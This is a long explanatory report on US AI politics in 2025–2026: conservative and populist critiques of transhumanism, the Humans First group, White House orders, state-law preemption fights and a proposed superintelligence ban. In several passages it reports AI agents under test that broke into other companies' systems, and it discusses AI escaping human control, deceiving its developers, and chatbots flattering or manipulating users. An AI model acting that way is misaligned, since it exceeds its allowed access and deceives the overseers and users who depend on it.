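Joe Allen, a technology writer who became an editor on War Room, has done a lot to make transhumanism a target for conservatives. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he argues that transhumanism is common among Silicon Valley's leaders and should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. He told several hundred people at a Baptist church that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI", KION reported.

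Allen supports the charge by listing what technology executives build and fund. In a talk described in Blaze Media's *'The Emperor vs. the Twink'*, he pointed out that Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants for paralysed patients, but Musk hopes hundreds of millions of healthy people will eventually have them. Altman has backed a company that screens embryos and another that wants to read brain waves with ultrasound. Allen thinks the two men are rivals working toward the same future, in which people merge with machines or fall behind.

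*AI must serve human flourishing*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, also notes that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly calls people "speciesists" if they object to AI replacing humanity, and that Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive. The article concludes that for the transhumanists who dominate the industry, the purpose of AI is to make mankind obsolete.

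These examples show that some powerful people in the industry hold transhumanist or similar beliefs, but not that the industry as a whole wants to make people obsolete. Someone who invests in brain implants may be trying to keep people relevant. Transhumanists also differ in their views on superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, later did more than almost anyone to publicise its dangers. Conservatives who treat all transhumanists as enemies may overlook some who would support the same limits.

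Conti makes a similar case without relying on scripture. He argues that language used to set human beings apart, and that talking machines with superhuman cognitive power would take that distinction away even if they were safe. He wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit AI that imitates human personality. A ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't fully answer his complaint, because it is partly about chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use.

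Some Christian leaders have addressed superintelligence directly. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders who support Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him about AI. They favoured tools that could cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk. He accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

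Pope Leo XIV has far more authority among Christians than any of these figures, and he doesn't belong to the conservative movement. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) *Rerum novarum* (1891) responded to the industrial revolution. He said AI now raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Conservative sceptics welcomed his own encyclical on the dangers of technology, *Magnifica humanitas*, according to The American Conservative. People on the left cite him too. *Rerum novarum* defended workers' associations as well as private property, and Leo has criticised the Trump administration's treatment of immigrants.

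The Vatican had set out its view of machine intelligence in *Antiqua et nova*, published in January 2025 under Pope Francis. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and warns against treating AI as a substitute for God. A Catholic who accepts this could still fear superintelligence, because a system may be able to outmanoeuvre people without understanding anything in the human sense.

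### Where the arguments meet, and who makes them

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, joins the religious and populist arguments most explicitly. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he traced the ambitions of today's technologists to Huxley and described their hope of living forever without bodies. He said America couldn't survive this quest for immortality, because the country rests on a belief in the worth of ordinary people. He also argued that AI was working against the working man and strengthening a rich elite. If God gave every person equal worth, a handful of technologists have no right to decide what becomes of everyone else, so religious conservatives have the same reason as populists to want the public in charge.

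Hawley objects to both superintelligence and AI's social effects. He has proposed keeping chatbot companions away from minors, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal testing of advanced AI.

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, talks mainly about AI's effects on children and communities. His proposed AI Bill of Rights would require a parent's permission for a child to have an account with a chatbot companion. The state senate passed it, but Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez said he would not hold a vote, Spitfire News reported. Conti also lists DeSantis with Sanders among politicians who warn that people could lose control of their destiny.

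Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, is more optimistic about the technology. He has promoted what he calls "pro-human" AI. Like DeSantis, he defends state laws against federal interference, and he wants states to keep the power to protect children from harmful chatbots. The child protection laws both governors want would not stop a company in California from training a superintelligence.

### Humans First

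Humans First has tried to build a mass movement from these arguments. Allen had summed up his beliefs as "humans first" by May 2025, and he says he began talking with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that summer about creating the group. Allen wasn't convinced by predictions of collective ruin, but he thought the warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to build a social movement on. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, registered the organisation that became Humans First, and the centre gave it a loan.

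The group launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan organisation with left and right wings. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left wing. The right wing included Amy Kremer, an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. The Daily Wire quotes her comparing conservative anger about AI to the "disconnect between the elites and the base" that produced the Tea Party.

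Humans First held at least nine town halls in March, starting in four Florida cities. Spitfire News reported that more than fifty people attended one in a Manhattan church, and that the audience seemed to lean liberal. The organisers wanted politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 technology companies or their biggest investors. They also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. People in the audience often had other worries. A student was afraid that AI would take entry-level jobs, and a therapist had patients who took their problems to chatbots and got flattering answers.

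In April the group rebranded as a conservative organisation under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. Some conservatives had also accused the group of being a front for effective altruists, and in Transformer's view this criticism played a significant part in the change. Kremer rejects the accusation and says she became involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults take their own lives.

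Humans First has its origins in the AI safety movement, but that doesn't show that its supporters are insincere. In July 2026 more than 30 people protested against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on a day of wildfire smoke and flash floods. Transformer spoke to several and found that they knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop the data centre, so their protest is also weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

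Humans First also puts other worries before superintelligence. Its *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk. The order may not be a ranking, but it suggests which worries the group expects to move conservatives. The same text rejects the national moratorium on data centres that Sanders supports, but defends each community's right to refuse a data centre.

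### The May 2026 letter

On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump its letter asking for an executive order on powerful AI models. More than 60 people signed it, including around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder listed Bannon, Kremer, Toscano, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, which supports conservative candidates, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signers. The letter thus had support from populists, religious conservatives and the AI safety movement.

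The letter's signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before release, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They listed risks to cybersecurity, infrastructure, finance, elections, biosecurity and the military. Most of these could come from people misusing a powerful model, so the case for approval would hold even if superintelligence were decades away. The signers also made the populist argument that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could profoundly affect national security, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. They did not ask for a halt to AI development, and they wanted America to lead the world in AI innovation.

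Trump did not agree to the checkpoint. His June order on AI oversight set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government early access to their models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

### Asking a distrusted government for help

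The signers want the federal government to decide which AI models companies may release, even though populists often say that federal agencies have persecuted conservatives. Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, a Christian advocacy group, attacked this position ten days after the letter. In The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026), he agrees that a few technology companies have too much power but thinks that giving it to the federal government would make matters worse. He recalls that the IRS singled out 292 conservative and Tea Party groups for scrutiny, and that the FBI made at least 17 significant errors in applications to monitor a Trump campaign associate. He argues that officials who could refuse to approve an AI model would have great influence over speech and business, and that their successors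 would inherit it.

The tax example should worry Kremer in particular, given her past in the Tea Party. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general found that the IRS had also used left-leaning search terms to pick out groups. That makes the episode less partisan, but officials still chose whom to investigate based on political names.

A more recent case also supports Maginnis. In early 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for "any lawful purpose". Gizmodo reports that the main disagreements were over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If every new model needed government approval, an administration could make a similar demand as a condition of release.

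The populists reply that voters can remove a president, but not the person who already decides which models reach the public. The letter's comparison with nuclear materials and aircraft is part of the same reply, since Americans already let the government license both.

This reply is partly right, since aircraft certification hasn't given presidents control over where people fly. But chatbots answer questions about elections, and an official who must approve one may be tempted to judge its politics. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the tests to specific abilities, such as helping someone make a bioweapon or escaping human control, and by letting companies appeal to a court. Bannon would rather have Trump act alone, because he expects legislation to be complicated and slow. An executive order may be quicker, but the next president could revoke it or use it against conservatives.

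Maginnis calls for transparency, constitutional restraint, parental authority and local influence. These measures might protect families from a bad chatbot, but they would do little about a model that could help design a pathogen, since one careless release anywhere could be enough to cause harm. The writer who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media builds AI tools himself and would like AI power to spread so widely that no company or country can dominate. That would address the fear of concentrated power, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Populists who worry about both dangers have to decide which worries them more.

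A similar conflict came up at the Manhattan town hall. Nearly everyone there raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance, but the organisers supported the Florida bill on children and chatbots. Spitfire News argues that the bill would probably force adults to upload identity documents to prove their age, an objection Allen dismissed.

Requiring approval before release also wouldn't cover AI that companies are still testing or using internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July, two months after the letter, were still being tested, so such a rule wouldn't have stopped them. A company could also use a superintelligence internally for months, perhaps to design a stronger one, without asking to release it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks asked the administration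 in June to consider AI that can improve itself without human help. His request came closer to addressing this problem, but it concerned voluntary tests.

American approval also cannot bind a laboratory in China. That would take an international agreement, and national populists have spent years opposing international bodies that limit American sovereignty. The curbs Bannon wants on exchanges with China would also make inspections harder, because inspectors must learn something about what the other side is doing. *Two Drinks With. . . Steve Bannon’s ‘Transhumanist Editor’* (Weiss, 2026) recounts Allen's story about America stopping alone, in which an immortal politician turns against technology and shuts down the economy, and China then takes over. Allen said he didn't expect it to happen.

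The arms control answer to Thiel could work for nationalists too. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each country let the other's inspectors visit its bases. Trump and Xi could try something similar, and Trump said after their meeting in May 2026 that they had talked about working together on guardrails. Conti, who shares much of the populists' hostility to the industry, welcomes the calls for a treaty to ban superintelligence. But inspectors could count missiles, whereas to enforce a ban on superintelligence they would have to know what large data centres were computing in every country with enough chips to develop it.

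## The Trump White House and the Republican fight over state AI laws

Technology investors helped elect Donald Trump in 2024, and so did the populists and religious conservatives who distrust them. On AI, his administration has mostly sided with the investors. The investors also badly wanted a federal law to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has repeatedly refused to pass one, and much of the opposition came from Republicans.

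### From Paris to "HOAX"

On January 23, 2025, three days after taking office, Trump issued an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments at a summit in Paris that February. Vance has ties to both camps. He once worked for an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, and he entered politics as a defender of the industrial towns that globalisation had hurt. In Paris he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. He promised that AI would make American workers more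 productive and not replace them.

Three months after his Paris speech, Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he worried about AI and had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving systems escape human control within a few years. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He thought the pope was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on the subject. Vance seems to believe in the danger more than his Paris speech suggested, but his concern about China leaves him without a policy for it.

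The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the same month Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases. The White House later summed up the plan as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations", but the plan also recommended government tests of the most capable models for national security risks and more research into how to understand and control AI systems. It advised agencies not to send AI money to states with burdensome AI laws, though it said Washington should leave prudent state laws alone.

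In June 2026 Trump created the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22, so Trump's last-minute postponement of the signing seems to have changed few terms.

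The order judges a model's danger only by its hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers wouldn't be covered. Hacking ability is still worth testing, because an AI system trying to escape human control would probably have to break into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did a month later. But the 30 days, like the approval Humans First asked for, would come too late to cover a company's internal use of a model.

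In September Trump answered Amodei's call to pace AI development with posts that called AI risk a hoax and blamed it on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Nicastro describes how the Pentagon, Republicans in Congress and Palantir executives spread the message, mostly by saying that America must beat China and blaming effective altruists for doubts about AI. Only three months earlier, Trump had declared in an order that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations".

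Trump's claim that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs has two problems. His term ends in January 2029, and a superintelligence might arrive under a president he considers neither strong nor smart. Even a strong and smart president can't stop a dangerous training run without knowing about it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of September 29 came two weeks after the hoax posts. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord had no detailed timetable until December 3, when officials met the signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates. Each company is to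 form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board will "aim" to have met.

The White House said in the same statement that the controls would monitor the "alignment" of models, so that they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a small-scale version of the danger Trump had dismissed in September. But each company hires its own auditor, and no court can punish a company that misses a deadline.

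In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. In mid-October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force had told the AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's 120-day clock runs out in February 2027.

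The administration has been more forceful about vocabulary. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order of September 29 tells agencies to write "SI" as well as "Super Intelligence". Trump later complained that a Fox News presenter was still saying "artificial intelligence" and told the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to make the new term mandatory. Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию* cites Bloomberg's assessment that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and might violate constitutional free speech protections. If the name catches on, a bill to ban superintelligence will sound to many voters like a ban on ChatGPT.

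In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira cited a Daily Beast report from around the time of the accord about a rift over AI policy between David Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. This split might explain why Trump's words changed so much from month to month. His policy changed much less, since he left companies free to refuse in June, September and December.

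Trump also stayed close to the industry after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month during a scandal, Trump and Vance pressed the company's directors to take him back, and they did. The episode strengthened a bipartisan push to add tighter limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions, although Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell one of its advanced chips to China.

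### Why state laws became the test

Preemption is a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws. It became the issue over which factions on the right tested their power, partly because Congress had passed no general AI law, leaving states to write most of the rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted.

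The states were also where social conservatives had been winning. Compact's *How Trump Can Save the Future* credits a movement against the harms of smartphones, social media and pornography with dozens of state laws and a 2025 Supreme Court decision that let Texas require pornography sites to check their users' ages. The same movement was now turning to AI, and a federal ban on state AI laws would have taken away its best tool.

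Technology investors objected to the same laws. A company usually sells one model to the whole country, so a strict law in one large state can change what everyone gets. In the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade*, an advocate named Chau argues that Congress must stop California and Colorado from erecting barriers to AI. The article's author remarks that this may make conservatives who believe in federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, uncomfortable.

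Republicans could support both the industry and the family in speeches. A preemption clause made them vote for one or the other.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on May 22, 2025, as part of Trump's large budget bill. New York and about half a dozen other states had been preparing laws to make AI companies more transparent, according to Compact's *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism*. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) pointed out that the proposal would also have nullified laws states had already passed.

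Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. A budget bill needs only a simple majority there, but everything in it must mainly concern spending or taxes. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding, so states that wanted a share of new funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

Josh Hawley and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed Ted Cruz's proposal to block state AI laws. The decisive Republican was Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that has a large music industry and had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers, but even those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this would let companies challenge almost any of them. Blackburn abandoned the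 deal a day later and said Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state laws.

Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates how much Republican senators disliked preemption, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he knew he would lose. The vote mainly shows that few senators wanted to defend a doomed provision that opponents could describe as a gift to technology companies at the expense of children.

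### The defence bill and the December order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language by November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Trump publicly asked for one federal standard. Ron DeSantis objected that the states would lose the power to protect children, political speech and local supplies of water and electricity. Hawley, Sanders of Arkansas and Marjorie Taylor Greene also opposed it. A defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the leaders had to win over Democrats as well as doubters in their own party. The leaders dropped the language in early December.

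After losing twice in Congress, the administration shifted to executive action (Bauschard, *Innovation and Emerging Technologies*, June 9, 2026). On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

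That draft law was to exempt several kinds of state law, including protections for children and most rules on data centres. Trump had thus conceded much of what Blackburn and DeSantis had fought for. The exemptions did not cover state laws that require frontier developers to report on the dangers of their models.

Only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, so an executive order can't. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows the administration's later attempts to override state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a theory that existing federal rules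 override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state laws.

An executive order can have an effect even if it isn't legally sound. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law that is mainly about giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the law since it passed.

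### A Republican bill in Utah

In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest of these developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. The bill would also have given employees who reported wrongdoing a right to sue.

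A state House committee approved Fiefia's AI bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Primary voters choose for many reasons, so his victory doesn't prove that they cared about frontier AI, but opposing the White House on the issue did not keep him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

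Fiefia's bill is unusual among the Republican proposals because it covers both children's safety and the dangers of the most capable models. If the White House had objected only to the part about the most capable models, it could have asked him to remove it. Instead it called the bill unfixable, which meant opposing the protections for children as well, two months after Trump had promised to leave such protections alone.

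### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has long wanted a federal standard, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered something in return for preemption. The draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years and required companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to undergo an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

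Labour unions and consumer groups attacked the trade, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

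Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers above the threshold Fiefia had used, 10²⁶ operations. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to tell the public about risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws such as those against fraud. Those three duties are the core of Fiefia's bill, so the federal law would block most of what he wanted to do about powerful models but still allow his rules for children.

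Congress had not passed the bill by the November elections. Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

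The election gave Trahan less reason to compromise. On November 19 she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may set stricter rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version also adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If she does, the partnership that produced the bill will end over state power.

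She will still need Republicans. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers (290 and 67, if every member votes). Some Republicans are willing to work on the subject. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is one of three leaders of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which already has more than two dozen members from both parties. Its members plan to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction, but they may not agree on preemption.

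### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule have a better case than the 99–1 vote suggests. People in Texas can't vote for California's legislators, but they may have to use an AI model that California's laws have shaped. Companies can also find it hard to comply with several states' laws at once. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told a Washington panel in December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. States may also define AI products differently. He thinks the burden falls hardest on small companies, which might leave some states. Keith (2026) reports the exchange in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

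CCIA's estimate of preemption's value is less convincing. Its chief economist calculated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption only slightly, preemption would produce little of the projected gain.

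The argument that state AI laws burden small companies is also weak against laws that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because training one requires a very big budget. It is much stronger against laws on chatbots or age checks, which can affect a start-up with ten employees.

The case for federal control of superintelligence is strong. An AI system that escaped from a data centre in Virginia wouldn't stay within the state, and only the federal government can run classified tests or negotiate with China. Fiefia accepts much of this. On the same panel, he said Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep their power over children's safety, deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) and fraud.

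These arguments support a good federal law, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked the states for ten years without one. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by including federal duties. The remaining problem is how quickly AI changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a three-year ban on state action. Three years before he spoke, the best model was GPT-4, which could not have carried out anything like the break-ins of July 2026. If a federal law blocked the states, Congress alone would have to keep the rules current, and it rarely updates technology laws that quickly.

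Trahan's floor would let the states respond faster, but companies would still face different rules in different places. Butler answers that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with little reason to go further. That might give Schruers the consistency he wants, though his members would probably dislike how strict the rules were.

### What each side thinks it was promised

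On September 9, 2026, a few minutes before Trump went on stage elsewhere in Dallas, Joe Allen and the investor Joe Lonsdale debated AI at Forum, an event where the new American right argues about the issues that divide it. Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, took the industry's side. Allen told a hard-right crowd that a data centre was an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". Smith (2026) gave Allen the win in his headline, *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

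The invasion Allen described was OpenAI's July incident. He had presented loss of control as a border problem, an issue his audience already cared about. The metaphor is crude, but the facts behind it are right. The two men also argued about children, data centres, billionaires and China, but not about preemption.

*The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a summer 2026 essay by John Ehrett in The New Atlantis, examines the grievance in more detail. Ehrett takes the terms of the alliance from a February 2025 talk in Washington by Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who proposed an alliance between technology and the family. Technology would let parents work from home, make education cheaper and give every child an endlessly patient AI tutor. In return, the two sides would stand together against what she saw as an overbearing state. The Department of Government Efficiency, a team of technologists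 Trump assigned to cut the federal bureaucracy, was supposed to show what the alliance could do.

A year later Ehrett declared it dead. He cites wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling, Silicon Valley's new interest in eugenics, and the administration's repeated attempts to stop states from imposing "even the mildest constraints" on AI. He thinks the failure was inevitable. Traditionalists believe a good life has limits, such as a body, a family, a place and a need for useful work, and in his view the people promoting AI treat them all as obstacles.

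Ehrett's best evidence is a conversation with a prominent investor who had told a meeting that AI would create a flood of small businesses. Ehrett asked him in the hallway what kind. After a moment, the investor said he meant AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett thought of a single mother who loses her call-centre job and needs another one immediately.

The technologists could also say they were disappointed. Boyle had described government as the common enemy, but her allies found social conservatives defending the power of fifty state governments to regulate them, and two years of trying have not produced a federal law to stop it. People like Lonsdale may well feel that they joined a party of small government and found Republicans like Josh Hawley who favor regulation.

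Neither side had a firm promise to begin with. Boyle was only one partner at one firm, and the talk was not a formal platform. Some religious conservatives had seen the problem at the time. Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* (2025) describes a warning from R. R. Reno, the editor of the magazine First Things, about the downsides of an alliance with people who hope to overcome matter through technology. City Journal offers a more hopeful view, noting that libertarians and traditionalists also disliked each other in the 1960s but worked together against a common enemy. For part of the right, that enemy might now be China. Ehrett doubts it, because the AI "race" has no finish line to mark when the sacrifices could stop.

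Ehrett's essay focuses on jobs and human nature rather than loss of control, so a superintelligence that always obeyed its owners would trouble him about as much as one that didn't.

### How far these fights concern superintelligence

The Republicans who defeated preemption in 2025 were mostly concerned with issues other than superintelligence. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and DeSantis added concerns about speech, water and electricity. The governors were defending their states' right to make laws. Greene came closest to the subject of superintelligence when she worried that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

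Each new proposal to override state AI laws has exempted more of the laws that social conservatives care about, and the dispute has narrowed to rules for the companies that might build a superintelligence.

| Proposal | State AI laws protecting children | State safety duties for frontier developers | What companies must do under federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Nothing new |
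| Law requested in Trump's order, December 2025 | Spared | Blocked if they conflict with federal policy | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Spared | New duties blocked in three areas | Disclose risks, accept audits, report incidents |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Spared | Allowed if stricter than federal law | The same, plus rules on recursive self-improvement |

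This narrowing could split the coalition that won in 2025. A senator who voted against the moratorium to protect children could vote for the FRONTIER Act without abandoning that concern. That would leave committed federalists and those who want stricter rules for frontier developers to oppose it, and they might be too few to win among Republicans. The letter from 203 state lawmakers suggests that federalists are still numerous, at least outside Washington.

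A vote on preemption is also a poor measure of what a politician thinks about superintelligence. The state rules in dispute require companies to publish plans and report accidents, but none would stop a company from training a superintelligence. A politician who fears superintelligence could therefore reasonably vote to override the states in exchange for strong federal limits. Another who considers it a fantasy could reasonably vote to protect the states out of concern about chatbots that harm teenagers.

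## Progressives and the proposal to ban superintelligence

Unlike the state laws that Republicans fought over, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid companies to build superintelligence. Its lead sponsors are Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats and their allies. Sanders came to the subject through his longstanding concern about billionaires' power over working people.

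### From lost jobs to loss of control

In October 2025 Sanders's staff on the Senate committee for health, education and labour published a report estimating that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, more than half the country's total. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT how far machines could take over each occupation, so it is an estimate of what is technically possible and a poor guide to what employers will do. The report proposed remedies the labour movement already wanted, such as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and seats for workers on company boards.

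Sanders raised loss of control early, but as one worry among many. His Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, discussed the economy, war and children's education before adding a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He also accused the technology's owners of greed. Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’* quotes him asking whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel lie awake worrying about workers, and answering that they were in it "to get richer and even more powerful". In February 2026 he gave a Senate speech on mass unemployment, inequality and existential risk, according to *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech* (Gairola, 2026).

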